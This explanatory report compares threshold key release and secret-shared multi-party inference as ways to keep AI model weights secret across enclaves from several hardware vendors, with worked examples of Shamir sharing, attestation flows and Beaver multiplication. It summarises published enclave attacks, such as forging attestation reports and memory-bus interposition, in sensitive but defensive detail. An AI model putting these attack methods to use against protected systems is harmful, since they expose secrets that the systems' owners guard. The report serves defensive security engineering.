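# Threshold key release and secret-shared inference: two ways to protect model weights across enclaves from different vendors

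## What are the two designs, and what do they protect?

Threshold key release and secret-shared inference are two ways to run a large AI model on computers its owner does not control, while keeping the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) secret from whoever does. Both use enclaves, which are hardware-isolated environments whose memory should stay unreadable to the machine's operator. Both also spread trust across several hardware vendors so that the owner doesn't have to rely entirely on one. In threshold release, the owner encrypts the weights with one key and splits that key into shares. Each share is stored by a keyholder, which is an enclave or service from a different vendor. Once enough keyholders have checked the software in another enclave and sent it their shares, that enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model normally.

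Secret-shared inference splits the weights into shares and never reassembles them. Each enclave holds a share of every weight, which on its own looks like random noise, and the enclaves compute each part of the answer jointly. No enclave ever holds the whole model, so a single compromised enclave can't leak it, but the enclaves have to exchange messages at almost every step of the computation. Threshold release avoids that communication, but the whole model sits in plaintext inside one enclave while it runs, and the other vendors' enclaves only control whether the key is released.

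### Why the weights matter

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the list of operations to perform and their sizes, and the weights, which are the billions of numbers those operations use. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, treats them as the product of everything expensive that goes into a model: the data, the computing power, and the refinements to the training method. A rival would need all of these to reproduce the weights, but a thief with a copy needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The study's prices are old, but the gap between them is large. Training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, while running a model for a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) cost less than half a cent.

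The thief also escapes the owner's controls. Usage monitoring and account bans work only on the owner's service, and no one can recall a file once it has spread. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer argued in a conference keynote that models able to catch security bugs before software ships will give defenders a lasting advantage, but that the advantage "inverts overnight" if the weights leak (Clinton, 2026).

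### Enclaves and the vendors behind them

Encrypting the stored weights does not protect them during ordinary inference, which needs them unencrypted. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), weights and prompts on an unprotected server are readable by the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among virtual machines), the host's operating system, a sufficiently privileged fellow tenant, and anyone with physical access. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but their list is uncontroversial.

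An enclave uses hardware to shut these parties out. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the hypervisor and operating system never hold, and it disables debugging tools that would otherwise expose a running program. On current servers, the enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to extend to them. Nvidia's GPUs have a confidential mode for this, with encrypted links between the CPU and GPU and between GPUs. An enclave fit for a large model therefore tends to depend on two vendors already, one for the CPU and one for the GPU.

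Attestation lets a remote party check what software an enclave is running. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, called a measurement. On request, the hardware signs a report containing that measurement, using a key the vendor has certified. The remote party checks that the chain of signatures leads back to the vendor and that the measurement matches software it has already audited. It sends the enclave a secret, such as a share of a weight key, only if both checks pass.

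Every step of that check depends on the vendor. If the signing key leaks, or the hardware signs a false measurement, an unprotected machine can pass for an enclave. *Teedao* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls reliance on one type of enclave a "central point of attack", and recent attacks support this description.

One of these concerns AMD. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described how a team at ETH Zurich broke SEV-SNP during startup, when a security co-processor fills in a table of who owns each page of memory. The team diverted those writes to a graphics card under its control, which left part of the real table blank and let the hypervisor rewrite the protections. The team then switched on debugging for a virtual machine that had forbidden it, and could read and change the machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts.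 In a second test, it copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, which a cloud operator does, but doesn't have to open the server. The researchers' own page, XCA's *Mior* (2026), calls the attack software-only. The team ran it on one recent AMD chip. AMD has written a firmware fix and planned to send server makers the platform update in December.

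Physical attacks have broken Intel's attestation too. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between processor and memory and records the traffic. Attestation for both of Intel's enclave types depends on one Intel-signed program. The team extracted a key from that program and used it to sign reports for software running without protection. They also passed off Nvidia's GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to forge Intel reports by silently dropping writes to memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigation because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope, and Intel's security notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), took the same position.

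Mixing vendors helps because their enclaves differ in design and so tend to fail in different ways, which forces an attacker to find a separate flaw for each. The messaging service Signal already relies on this in its key-recovery system, which, as Xu and colleagues describe, spreads shares of a user's secret over several vendors' enclaves and several cloud providers. The protection is strong against a flaw like Mior, which exploits a quirk of AMD's start-up. It is weaker against attacks on the memory bus, since Chuang and colleagues used their device to extract secrets from both Intel and AMD machines. Using three vendors therefore provides less independence than it appears to if one operator runs all the servers in one building.

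### Secret sharing and computing on shares

Secret sharing splits a value into pieces, called shares, so that a set number of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing about it. Suppose an owner wants to split the number 42 among three parties, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 100. The owner picks two shares at random, say 17 and 88, and then chooses 37 as the third, because 17 + 88 + 37 = 142, which leaves a remainder of 42. Someone who holds only 17 and 88 learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have, because every value of the third share is equally likely and each would give a different secret.

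This version needs all three shares. Other schemes work with any two of the three, so losing one share does no harm. A lower threshold makes the system easier to keep running, but it also means an attacker needs to steal fewer shares.

Threshold release uses secret sharing only to store the key as shares until someone combines them. Secret-shared inference also needs secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several parties compute on shares and reveal only the result. To add two shared values, each party adds the shares it holds, and the sums are shares of the answer. To multiply them, the parties have to exchange messages. Additions and multiplications are enough to build or closely approximate any calculation, including a language model's.

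MPC by itself assumes that the parties do not pool their shares. Ordinarily, the organisations involved just promise not to. Placing each party in an enclave from a different vendor helps enforce that promise in hardware, because an operator who hosts all the machines still cannot pool the shares without breaking more than one kind of enclave.

Secret-shared inference may not be practical for a large model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared enclaves with cryptographic methods, such as computing directly on encrypted numbers, and found that only enclaves were viable for language models at the time.

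### What the model computes

The overhead of both designs depends on how a model uses its weights. As an example, a model might have 70 billion weights, arranged in 80 layers with a hidden size of 8,192. At two bytes per weight, the file is 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

The model is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It represents each token as a vector, here a list of 8,192 numbers, and passes that vector through the layers in order. The layers share one design, but each has its own weights, some 875 million of them. Inside a layer, in a typical version, the following happens:

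1. Normalisation rescales the vector so that its entries have a standard spread. This takes a division and a square root.
2. Attention multiplies the vector by three weight matrices, which produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and gets a score s for each. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1: the fraction for token i is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all tokens j. The model averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by a fourth weight matrix and adds it to the original vector.
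3. After another normalisation, the feed-forward step multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer, applies an activation function to each entry (a simple one replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplies by a second matrix that shortens the vector again, and adds the result back in.

After the 80th layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The model then runs another pass on the new token, reusing the keys and values stored from earlier passes.

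Inference alternates between two kinds of work. The products with weight matrices involve only multiplication and addition, while softmax, activation and normalisation are nonlinear and need exponentials, comparisons or roots. In plaintext, the matrix products take most of the effort. On shares, the nonlinear steps do, because each needs several exchanges of messages while a matrix product needs only one (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*). The layers must also run in sequence. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through 80 layers, or 40,000 layers one after another, so any delay inside a layer recurs 40,000 times.

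Suppose the owner of this model has enclaves from three vendors, A, B and C. Under threshold release, an enclave from each vendor holds a share of the weight key, which is typically 32 bytes long, and one large enclave with GPUs, say from vendor A, ends up with all 140 gigabytes of weights in plaintext. Under secret-shared inference, the enclaves from A, B and C each hold shares of all 70 billion weights, and all three take part in every pass. Enclaves that only hold key shares need no GPUs, but enclaves that compute on shares of a model this size almost certainly do. If all three use Nvidia's GPUs, a single vendor's hardware handles all the shares.

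### Threats and assets

Five threats matter here, and what each can achieve depends on the design.

- The cloud operator runs the hypervisor, the BIOS and the storage, and its staff can touch the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, which is the sensible starting point.
- An intruder comes in from outside and, at worst, gains the operator's powers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI companies, plan for state operations on the scale of a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion.
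- An insider works for the operator or for the model's owner. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, want to limit how many people can get at the weights on their own. A single key service falls short of that: Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever takes over an administrator's cloud account can edit the service's access policy and decrypt the model. Splitting the key among keyholders under separate administrators removes that shortcut.
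- A hardware flaw is an honest vendor's mistake, as with Mior.
- A dishonest vendor plants a flaw on purpose or signs false attestation reports. It may also do so unknowingly, if someone has tampered with its source code or its chips. No check against the vendor's own signature will catch this, and it is the best reason to want more than one vendor.

The weights are the first asset to protect, ahead of prompts and answers, because a leaked prompt harms the person who wrote it, while leaked weights permanently give an outsider the model. A system can protect either without protecting the other. Threshold release exposes prompts to the enclave that runs the model, but not to the enclave's operator as long as the enclave remains secure. Secret-shared inference can split the prompts into shares along with the weights. Das and colleagues note that prompt length, token count and traffic volume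 can still leak from systems that encrypt everything else.

Both designs usually leave the architecture visible. Parties that compute on shares must know which operation comes next and how large each matrix is. Threshold release could hide more by using a generic loader program, described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, that receives the architecture encrypted along with the weights. The gain may be modest. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since many engineers need to know it and one of them could memorize it.

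Neither design prevents distillation, in which a customer collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the things to protect for this reason. Enclaves and MPC both return the correct answer to any authorised user, so the service around the model has to defend against distillation, for instance by limiting who may query the model and how much.

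## How does a key held in shares unlock a model inside one enclave?

Threshold release has two stages. The owner encrypts the weights and splits the key into shares once for each version of the model, and the keyholders release their shares every time an inference enclave starts. After an enclave has loaded the model, it can continue to serve requests without the keyholders.

### Encrypting the weights and splitting the key

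The owner of the 70-billion-weight model generates a random 32-byte weight key and encrypts the 140-gigabyte file with it. An authenticated cipher is the sensible choice because it attaches a short check value to each block, so decryption fails visibly if the key is wrong or someone has altered the block. The owner can then keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept weaker security for this file than for the enclave, since nobody can read it without the key. They also warn that if the owner trained the model outside an enclave, an unencrypted copy still exists and may be easier to steal than anything described below.

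The owner then splits the key so that any t of the n keyholders can restore it. The usual method is Shamir's scheme, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a threshold of two, it works because at least two points are needed to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is the number 11, and the arithmetic keeps remainders as before, this time after division by 17 (written "mod 17"). The owner picks a slope at random, say 5, which gives the line

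f(x) = 11 + 5x mod 17.

The key is the height of the line at x = 0. Keyholder A receives the height at x = 1, which is 16. B receives the height at x = 2, which is 21 and leaves 4. C receives the height at x = 3, which is 26 and leaves 9. Any two of them can now work back to x = 0. If their positions are i and j, then

key = (j·f(i) − i·f(j)) / (j − i) mod 17.

- A and B get (2·16 − 1·4) / 1 = 28, which leaves 11.
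- B and C get (3·4 − 2·9) / 1 = −6, and adding 17 gives 11.
- A and C get (3·16 − 1·9) / 2 = 39/2. Here 39 leaves 5, and dividing by 2 means multiplying by 9, because 2·9 = 18 leaves 1. The result is 45, which leaves 11.

As in the earlier three-way split, one share alone reveals nothing about the key, because the owner chose the line's slope at random and a line through A's point can start at any of the 17 possible keys. The slope would be 16 for a key of 0, 15 for a key of 1, and so on.

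For a threshold of t, the owner replaces the line with a polynomial that has t − 1 random coefficients, so any t points determine it. Each contributing keyholder i multiplies its share by the product of j/(j − i) over the other contributors j, and the sum of the results is the key. For a real 32-byte key, the owner either replaces 17 with a prime slightly above 2²⁵⁶ or splits the key one byte at a time. Either way, a share is about as long as the key, so each keyholder stores about 32 bytes regardless of the model's size.

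Before sending out a share, the owner checks the attestation of the keyholder that will receive it. With three vendors, the owner has to check three kinds of report. The keyholder then has to store its share, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that some enclaves built on virtual machines have no confidential storage that survives a restart. That leaves the option of never shutting the enclave down and keeping its secrets in encrypted memory. If one such keyholder restarts and loses its share, the other two shares are still enough in a two-of-three split.

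Owners of the most dangerous models have another reason to do all of this inside an enclave. RAND's two highest security levels call for a weight key that an enclave generates and stores. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this to mean, in effect, that the key service must run inside the inference enclave. Threshold release doesn't fit that reading, because the key moves between enclaves in encrypted pieces. But if an enclave also creates and splits the key, no machine outside an enclave holds the whole key, which seems to be the requirement's purpose.

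### From boot to plaintext

With the shares in place, the owner no longer needs to be involved. Starting the model on a machine with vendor A's CPU then goes as follows:

1. The operator boots the inference enclave from an image that contains a program for loading and running models, and no secrets. The hardware measures the image as it loads.
2. Each keyholder sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that the keyholder will accept only once.
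3. The enclave generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, in its own memory. It puts a fingerprint of the public key and the nonces into the part of the attestation report reserved for a program's own data, and the CPU signs the report. The GPUs sign evidence of their own state.
4. Each keyholder checks this evidence against its policy.
5. A keyholder that is satisfied encrypts its share to the enclave's public key and sends it. The message passes through the operator's machine, which can't read it.
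6. The enclave decrypts the shares. As soon as it has two, it combines them into the weight key.
7. The enclave fetches the encrypted file, decrypts it block by block in CPU memory and passes the blocks over an encrypted link to the GPUs, which keep the plaintext weights in their own memory.
8. The enclave overwrites the weight key, the shares and its private key.

Up to step 5, nobody can read the weights without breaking into two keyholders. At step 6, one enclave holds the 32-byte key that decrypts the whole file. Plaintext weights accumulate in that enclave during step 7, and by the end of the step it holds all 140 gigabytes, which stay there for as long as the model runs.

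Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design follows much the same steps, with a single key service instead of three keyholders. So does NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a document for model providers whose customers run the hardware. Splitting the key therefore changes little in the protocol. The enclave has to satisfy several services instead of one and do the small sum in step 6.

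Without the link between the public key and the attestation report in step 3, the operator could start a genuine enclave, take its report and forward it with the operator's own public key. The keyholders would find nothing wrong with the report and would encrypt their shares to the operator's key. With the link in place, the operator can still forward messages but can't decrypt the replies. The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old report from an enclave that was in good order at the time.

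In step 4, a keyholder mostly checks evidence against lists. In NVIDIA's flow, the verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware or software measurements, disabled security features, certificates the vendor has revoked, and GPUs in an unapproved state. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that a system must withhold the key if anything fails to match, and must log each release without recording prompts, weights or keys.

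These checks protect the model only if each keyholder makes them for itself. NVIDIA separates the verifier, which examines the evidence, from the key broker, which acts on the result. If three keyholders all relied on one verifier, whoever controlled it could collect every share with a single false approval. Each keyholder should also get the list of approved measurements from the owner, never from the machine requesting the key. Even with separate checks, every keyholder relies on vendor A's signature, so a forged report with a valid vendor A signature would get past them all.

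A correct measurement also shows only which program is running. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, which runs AI workloads in enclaves, points out in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) that if the approved program has a function for exporting weights, attestation won't remove it. Someone has to read the source code and then check that the program in the enclave was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, which turns the same source into exactly the same file every time, so the owner and the operator can each build the program and compare the results. This works only if compiling the program, packing it into a container and packing the container into an enclave image are all reproducible. For threshold release, each keyholder's administrator could do the same check before approving a measurement.

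In step 7, if the GPU can attest to its own state and receive a key directly, the keyholders could instead send their shares to the GPU, and the CPU would only pass along encrypted data it couldn't read. The CPU vendor would then no longer be able to expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this option for a single key service. The more common arrangement decrypts the weights in a CPU enclave and encrypts them again for the GPU, so a flaw in either the enclave or the GPU could expose them.

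Erasing the key in step 8 makes theft harder, even though the decrypted weights stay in memory. The encrypted file is in ordinary storage, so while the key is in the enclave's memory, an attacker who can read just those 32 bytes can get the whole model. Once the key is gone, the attacker has to extract 140 gigabytes, which takes longer and is easier to notice. The drawback is that the keyholders have to take part again at every restart.

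The keyholders have nothing to do between starts, so they can also stay disconnected most of the time. For very risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an enclave has to load the weights. A request at any other time would then fail, regardless of the evidence sent with it.

### Decrypting without rebuilding the keyholders' key

The keyholders can also hold shares of a second key instead of the weight key itself. This second key never exists in one piece. The owner uses it to encrypt, or wrap, the weight key and stores the wrapped version beside the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call wrapping one key with another "envelope encryption" and describe it as common practice. When an enclave requests the model, each keyholder applies its share to the wrapped weight key and sends back a partial result. Enough partial results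 together unwrap the weight key.

Haller, Leinweber and colleagues (2026) built SpliTEE, a software library that can decrypt in this way, and describe it in *Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography*. They wrote it for groups of servers that have to decrypt or sign messages jointly. The paper doesn't discuss AI models, but the method also applies to them.

The numbers from the Shamir example are enough to show how it works. Let 11 now be the private wrapping key, with the same shares: 16 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C. Take a number g whose powers repeat after 17 steps, so that g¹⁷ = 1 and exponents behave like numbers mod 17. The matching public key is h = g¹¹. To wrap the weight key, the owner picks a random number r, publishes k = gʳ and encrypts the weight key with hʳ. Since hʳ is the same number as k¹¹, anyone who can compute k¹¹ can unwrap the weight key. No one knows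 11, but A can compute k¹⁶ and B can compute k⁴. The inference enclave squares A's number and divides it by B's:

(k¹⁶)² / k⁴ = k²⁸ = k¹¹.

This is the earlier sum, 2·16 − 1·4, carried out in the exponent. At realistic sizes, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover 16 from k¹⁶ in a reasonable time. The enclave therefore learns k¹¹, and with it the weight key, but not the shares or the wrapping key.

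To add a model, the owner only needs to create a new weight key and wrap it with the public key, without contacting the keyholders. Each keyholder uses the same share for every model. The wrapping key also doesn't have to be generated in a single place that someone could attack. SpliTEE's enclaves first attest to one another and then generate the key jointly, so each gets a share and none ever holds the whole key.

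SpliTEE would need one change before it could protect a model. Its servers broadcast their partial results to one another and combine them outside the enclaves. That suits a group that wants to read a message together, but if the servers were decrypting a wrapped weight key, the operator would get the key. Each keyholder would instead have to encrypt its partial result to the inference enclave, as it would a share, and that enclave would have to combine the results.

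The library also has a common-key version, in which every enclave stores the entire private key and uses it once enough servers have signed their approval. This version is simpler, but breaking a single enclave exposes the key. Haller and colleagues found that storing the whole key does little to speed up decryption. Compared with conventional threshold encryption, which doesn't use enclaves, the common-key version ran 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast and the split-key version 1.2 to 2.5 times as fast. For signatures, the common-key version had a much larger advantage, running 20.7 to 27.5 times as fast as the conventional scheme, compared with 2.2 to 4 times for the split-key version. Unlocking a model takes one decryption per start, so there is no good reason to choose the common key here.

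The split-key version is fast because of how it catches wrong answers. Conventional schemes make each server prove mathematically that it used its real share, which is slow. In SpliTEE, the enclave signs its partial result, and the signature counts as the proof. An attacker who breaks into an enclave can therefore sign a false result. This doesn't expose the wrapping key, but it makes the unwrapping fail. The servers can detect the failure because the encryption ties each message to one particular key. They then try different combinations of partial results until one works, which reveals who sent the false result. This search is slow with many servers, but two-of-three has only three combinations to try. Plain Shamir sharing can use the same method if all three keyholders respond. For example, if C sends 10 when its share is 9, combining B's and C's shares gives a key of 9, which the cipher's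 check values reject.

The weights are still decrypted while the model runs. The wrapping key stays split, but the inference enclave ends up with the whole weight key and uses it to decrypt the same file as before. Even if the keyholders decrypted the file jointly, without rebuilding the weight key, one enclave would still hold 140 gigabytes of plaintext. A GPU needs the actual numbers in a weight matrix to multiply a vector by it, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat full decryption as a requirement of inference. In June 2025 they judged that homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers, was not yet mature enough for models of this size.

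### What the existing designs protect

Several working systems release keys to attested enclaves. Some protect model weights and others split the key, but none of the systems described below does both.

*SeSeMI* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a research system that guards weights with one key service. It is designed for serverless computing, in which a cloud provider starts and stops small instances as requests arrive. A model's owner can't check each instance, because the provider hides them and they may last only a short time. Instead, the owner checks one permanent enclave, called KeyService, and gives it the model key along with a rule that names the program and the users allowed to have the model. KeyService then checks every new instance on the owner's behalf. Users deposit keys for their requests in the same way, so the model runs only if both the owner and the user have agreed to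 it. The instance decrypts the model and the request inside its own enclave. KeyService checks a measurement of the program that loads the model, not of the model itself, so owners and users can calculate the measurement independently.

A keyholder in threshold release does much the same job as KeyService, so SeSeMI is a useful guide to how one would work. But KeyService is a single enclave that holds every model's key, and the whole system runs on Intel's SGX. Hu and colleagues assume that SGX works correctly and do not consider physical attacks or side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example).

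OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026, also protects weights and relies on a single service. It is an open format for a file that travels with the encrypted model and lists the software and hardware allowed to decrypt it. The model's builder and a custodian both sign the file, and the custodian runs the key broker. Like a keyholder, the broker sends a fresh challenge and seals a key to the enclave that answers, but it releases the whole model key rather than a share. Requiring two signatures spreads some trust, since neither party can add a program to the list without the other, but it doesn't help if someone breaks into the broker.

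Under the format, the enclave keeps the key after loading and must renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the enclave must stop serving and wipe the key. This lets the owner withdraw a model, which erasing the key right after loading would not. Withdrawal depends on the enclave's software following these rules, and Siddique cautions that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the memory is clean.

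The evidence that this works on real machines comes from OPAQUE, which says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The public demonstration only runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder for the key. When Siddique ran an example, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The 91 public tests check the same kind of logic and don't verify GPU signatures. Anyone building a keyholder could still use the format, because a keyholder needs a policy signed by several parties and a way to check reports from more than one vendor.

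*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) splits a key into shares and rebuilds it inside an enclave, much as threshold release would, but the key protects prompts and answers rather than weights. The system lets outsiders check that an AI service ran the model it promised. The operator runs the model and publishes the prompt and the answer, encrypted to the application's public key. Anyone who doubts the result can challenge it within a set period. A committee of verifiers then repeats the computation, which EigenAI has engineered to give bit-for-bit identical output. Each verifier starts an enclave and proves to the holders of the key shares that the enclave is running the approved software. The enclave collects t of the n shares, rebuilds the application's private key, decrypts the record, reruns the model and compares the two answers. If at least two thirds of the committee find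 a match, the result stands. Otherwise, the operator loses its deposit.

The rebuilt key can decrypt every record encrypted to that application, even though a challenge concerns only one. Each verifier on the committee also temporarily holds a copy of the key in its enclave. Joint decryption, as in SpliTEE, would avoid this risk because the share holders could decrypt only the disputed record without rebuilding the key. A key for model weights carries less of this risk if the owner uses a different key for each model.

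The clearest precedent for a split key in a commercial service is Google's Aggregation Service, which totaled encrypted reports of how people responded to advertisements without showing advertisers the individual reports. According to Accenture, a consulting firm, two coordinators each held part of the key needed to decrypt the reports. Google was one coordinator and hired Accenture to be the other. Browsers and phones encrypted their reports with keys the coordinators published, and the coordinators supplied the decryption keys only to an approved version of the software running in an enclave. Each coordinator also kept a full copy of a ledger of past jobs. According to Google's *Coordinator Purpose In Aggregation Service*, the ledger prevented anyone from processing the same reports twice. Holders of a weight key could similarly count how often a model has started, and refuse to release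 their shares if the number looked wrong.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service. Google's *Validating the security of the Aggregation Service* quotes NCC Group as finding no flaws in the design and no significant way for an outsider to obtain a complete key. By then, Google's partner was running its half on Amazon's cloud. The arrangement was meant to guard against one company misusing the key, not against one vendor's faulty hardware.

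In October 2025 Google announced that it was retiring most of the advertising technology around the service, including both of the interfaces that supplied it with reports, and gave low adoption as a reason. Too few advertisers wanted the product, which is little evidence about split keys. While it ran, the service showed that two separate companies could each hold part of a key and routinely release it to an enclave. However, its keys decrypted advertising reports, which would have been worth far less to a thief than the weights of a leading model.

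## How can enclaves run a model whose weights none of them holds?

Secret-shared inference replaces each multiplication in the model with a short protocol in which several enclaves work on their own shares and finish with shares of the product. The rest of the model must also run on shares. Softmax, activation and normalisation are the hard part because they depend on comparing numbers that no enclave can read.

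### Turning weights into shares

Secret sharing needs whole numbers that wrap around at some limit, like the remainders after division by 100 in the earlier example. Real systems often use 2⁶⁴ as the limit, because processors already discard anything beyond 64 bits. Mathematicians call this set a ring. Weights are mostly fractions, so the owner multiplies each one by a fixed power of two and rounds the result. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs language models on shares held by three servers. It uses 64-bit numbers with 18 bits for the fraction, so 0.75 becomes 0.75 × 2¹⁸ = 196,608. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the ring, so −0.75 becomes 2⁶⁴ − 196,608, just as 97 can stand for −3 when the limit is 100.

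The owner then splits each number into random shares that add up to it modulo 2⁶⁴. Each share takes eight bytes, even if the original weight took two, so one share of each of the 70 billion weights fills 560 gigabytes, four times the size of the original file.

Enclaves can add hidden numbers without sending each other anything. Suppose two enclaves hold shares of a weight w = 7 and an input x = 5, and subtract 100 from any total that reaches 100. The first enclave has shares 60 and 22, and the second has 47 and 83. Each adds its own two shares, so the first gets 82 and the second gets 130, which becomes 30. These results add up to 112, which becomes 12, the correct sum. The enclaves can also multiply a hidden number by a public one without messages, since each multiplies its own share by the public number.

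Multiplying two hidden numbers, w and x, is different because the product (60 + 47)·(22 + 83) includes 60·83 and 47·22, which each need one share from each enclave. The enclaves can't swap shares, because then each would know w and x.

### Multiplying with prepared random numbers

Donald Beaver published the usual solution in 1991. Before the computation starts, someone picks two random numbers, a and b, works out c = a·b, and gives the enclaves shares of all three. Cryptographers call matched random numbers like these correlated randomness, and they call whoever prepares them the dealer. Here a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12:

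| | Value | First enclave's share | Second enclave's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 7 | 60 | 47 |
| x | 5 | 22 | 83 |
| a | 3 | 91 | 12 |
| b | 4 | 70 | 34 |
| c | 12 | 55 | 57 |

1. Each enclave subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. The first gets 69 and 52, and the second gets 35 and 49.
2. The enclaves send each other these differences and add them up. Both now know that w − a = 4 and x − b = 1. Revealing a value in this way is called opening it.
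3. Since w = a + 4 and x = b + 1, the product is ab + 4b + 1a + 4·1, or 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35. Each enclave computes its part of this sum from its own shares. The first gets 55 + 4·70 + 91 + 4 = 430, which leaves 30. The second gets 57 + 4·34 + 12 = 205, which leaves 5. Only the first adds the final 4·1, so that it counts once.

The enclaves now hold 30 and 5, which are shares of 35. The opened numbers reveal nothing about w or x. Every value of a was equally likely, so w − a = 4 is consistent with every possible weight.

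The method extends to a whole weight matrix W and an input vector x. The dealer prepares a random matrix M of the same shape as W, a random vector b, and their product c = M·b. The enclaves open D = W − M and e = x − b, and compute shares of

W·x = c + D·b + M·e + D·e.

The weights stay the same from one token to the next, so the enclaves open D only once, when they load the model, but each new input needs a new b and c. Suppose the next input in the small example is 9. With a new b of 2, c is 3·2 = 6 and the enclaves open 9 − 2 = 7. The masked weight is still 4, so they get 6 + 4·2 + 7·3 + 4·7 = 63, the correct product. If the dealer had reused b = 4, the enclaves would have opened 9 − 4 = 5 after opening 1 for the previous input, and could have subtracted to learn that the two inputs differ by exactly 4. For the same reason, M can mask only one weight matrix.

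This saves a lot of traffic. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million entries, so each enclave sends 537 megabytes to open D. For each token after that, it sends only its share of e, which is 8,192 numbers, or about 65 kilobytes.

### Three enclaves with two shares each

With a third enclave, no one has to prepare products in advance. PUMA uses replicated secret sharing, in which the owner splits each number into three shares and gives each enclave two. Enclave A gets the first and second, B the second and third, and C the third and first. Each enclave is missing one share, so it learns nothing about the number, but any two enclaves together have all three shares.

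Multiplying two numbers that are each split three ways gives nine smaller products. For every one of them, some enclave holds both factors. If the shares of w = 7 are 17, 88 and 2, and the shares of x = 5 are 40, 31 and 34, the enclaves divide the work like this:

| Enclave | Shares of w | Shares of x | Local sum | Remainder | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 88 | 40, 31 | 17·40 + 88·40 + 17·31 | 27 | 77 |
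| B | 88, 2 | 31, 34 | 88·31 + 2·31 + 88·34 | 82 | 95 |
| C | 2, 17 | 34, 40 | 2·34 + 17·34 + 2·40 | 26 | 63 |

The remainders add up to 135, which leaves 35 modulo 100. Each enclave now has one share of the answer but needs two, so each adds a mask to its result, and then B sends to A, C sends to B, and A sends to C. Without the masks, B's 82 would give A an equation linking the third shares of w and x, the two numbers A isn't supposed to know. The masks are 50, 13 and 37, which add up to 100, so they cancel out. The enclaves can generate masks like these from random seeds without sending any messages.

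To multiply matrices, each enclave adds up its local products before it sends anything, so it sends one number for each entry of the output. If the feed-forward step expands a vector from 8,192 numbers to 30,000, each enclave does over 700 million multiplications and sends 30,000 numbers. Shortening the vector again takes just as many multiplications, but each enclave sends only 8,192 numbers.

Dong and colleagues intend the three servers to belong to different cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and think it reasonable to assume that large companies won't collude. The design considered here replaces each server with an enclave from a different hardware vendor. The owner checks each enclave's attestation and sends it two shares of every weight. As in PUMA, the owner does this only once per model, because the enclaves can reuse the shares for every request.

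### Rescaling and comparing hidden numbers

Multiplying two numbers that each have 18 fractional bits gives a product with 36. The enclaves have to drop the last 18 bits after each multiplication, or the numbers would outgrow the ring within a few steps.

An enclave can't simply drop the last digits of its own share. Suppose the enclaves want to drop the last digit of 35 to get 3. If the shares are 18 and 17, shortening them gives 1 and 1, which add up to 2, an error small enough that it hardly matters. But the shares could also be 80 and 55, which add up to 135 and wrap around at 100 to give 35. Shortening them gives 8 and 5, which add up to 13 instead of 3. In a 64-bit ring, the same mistake would ruin the calculation.

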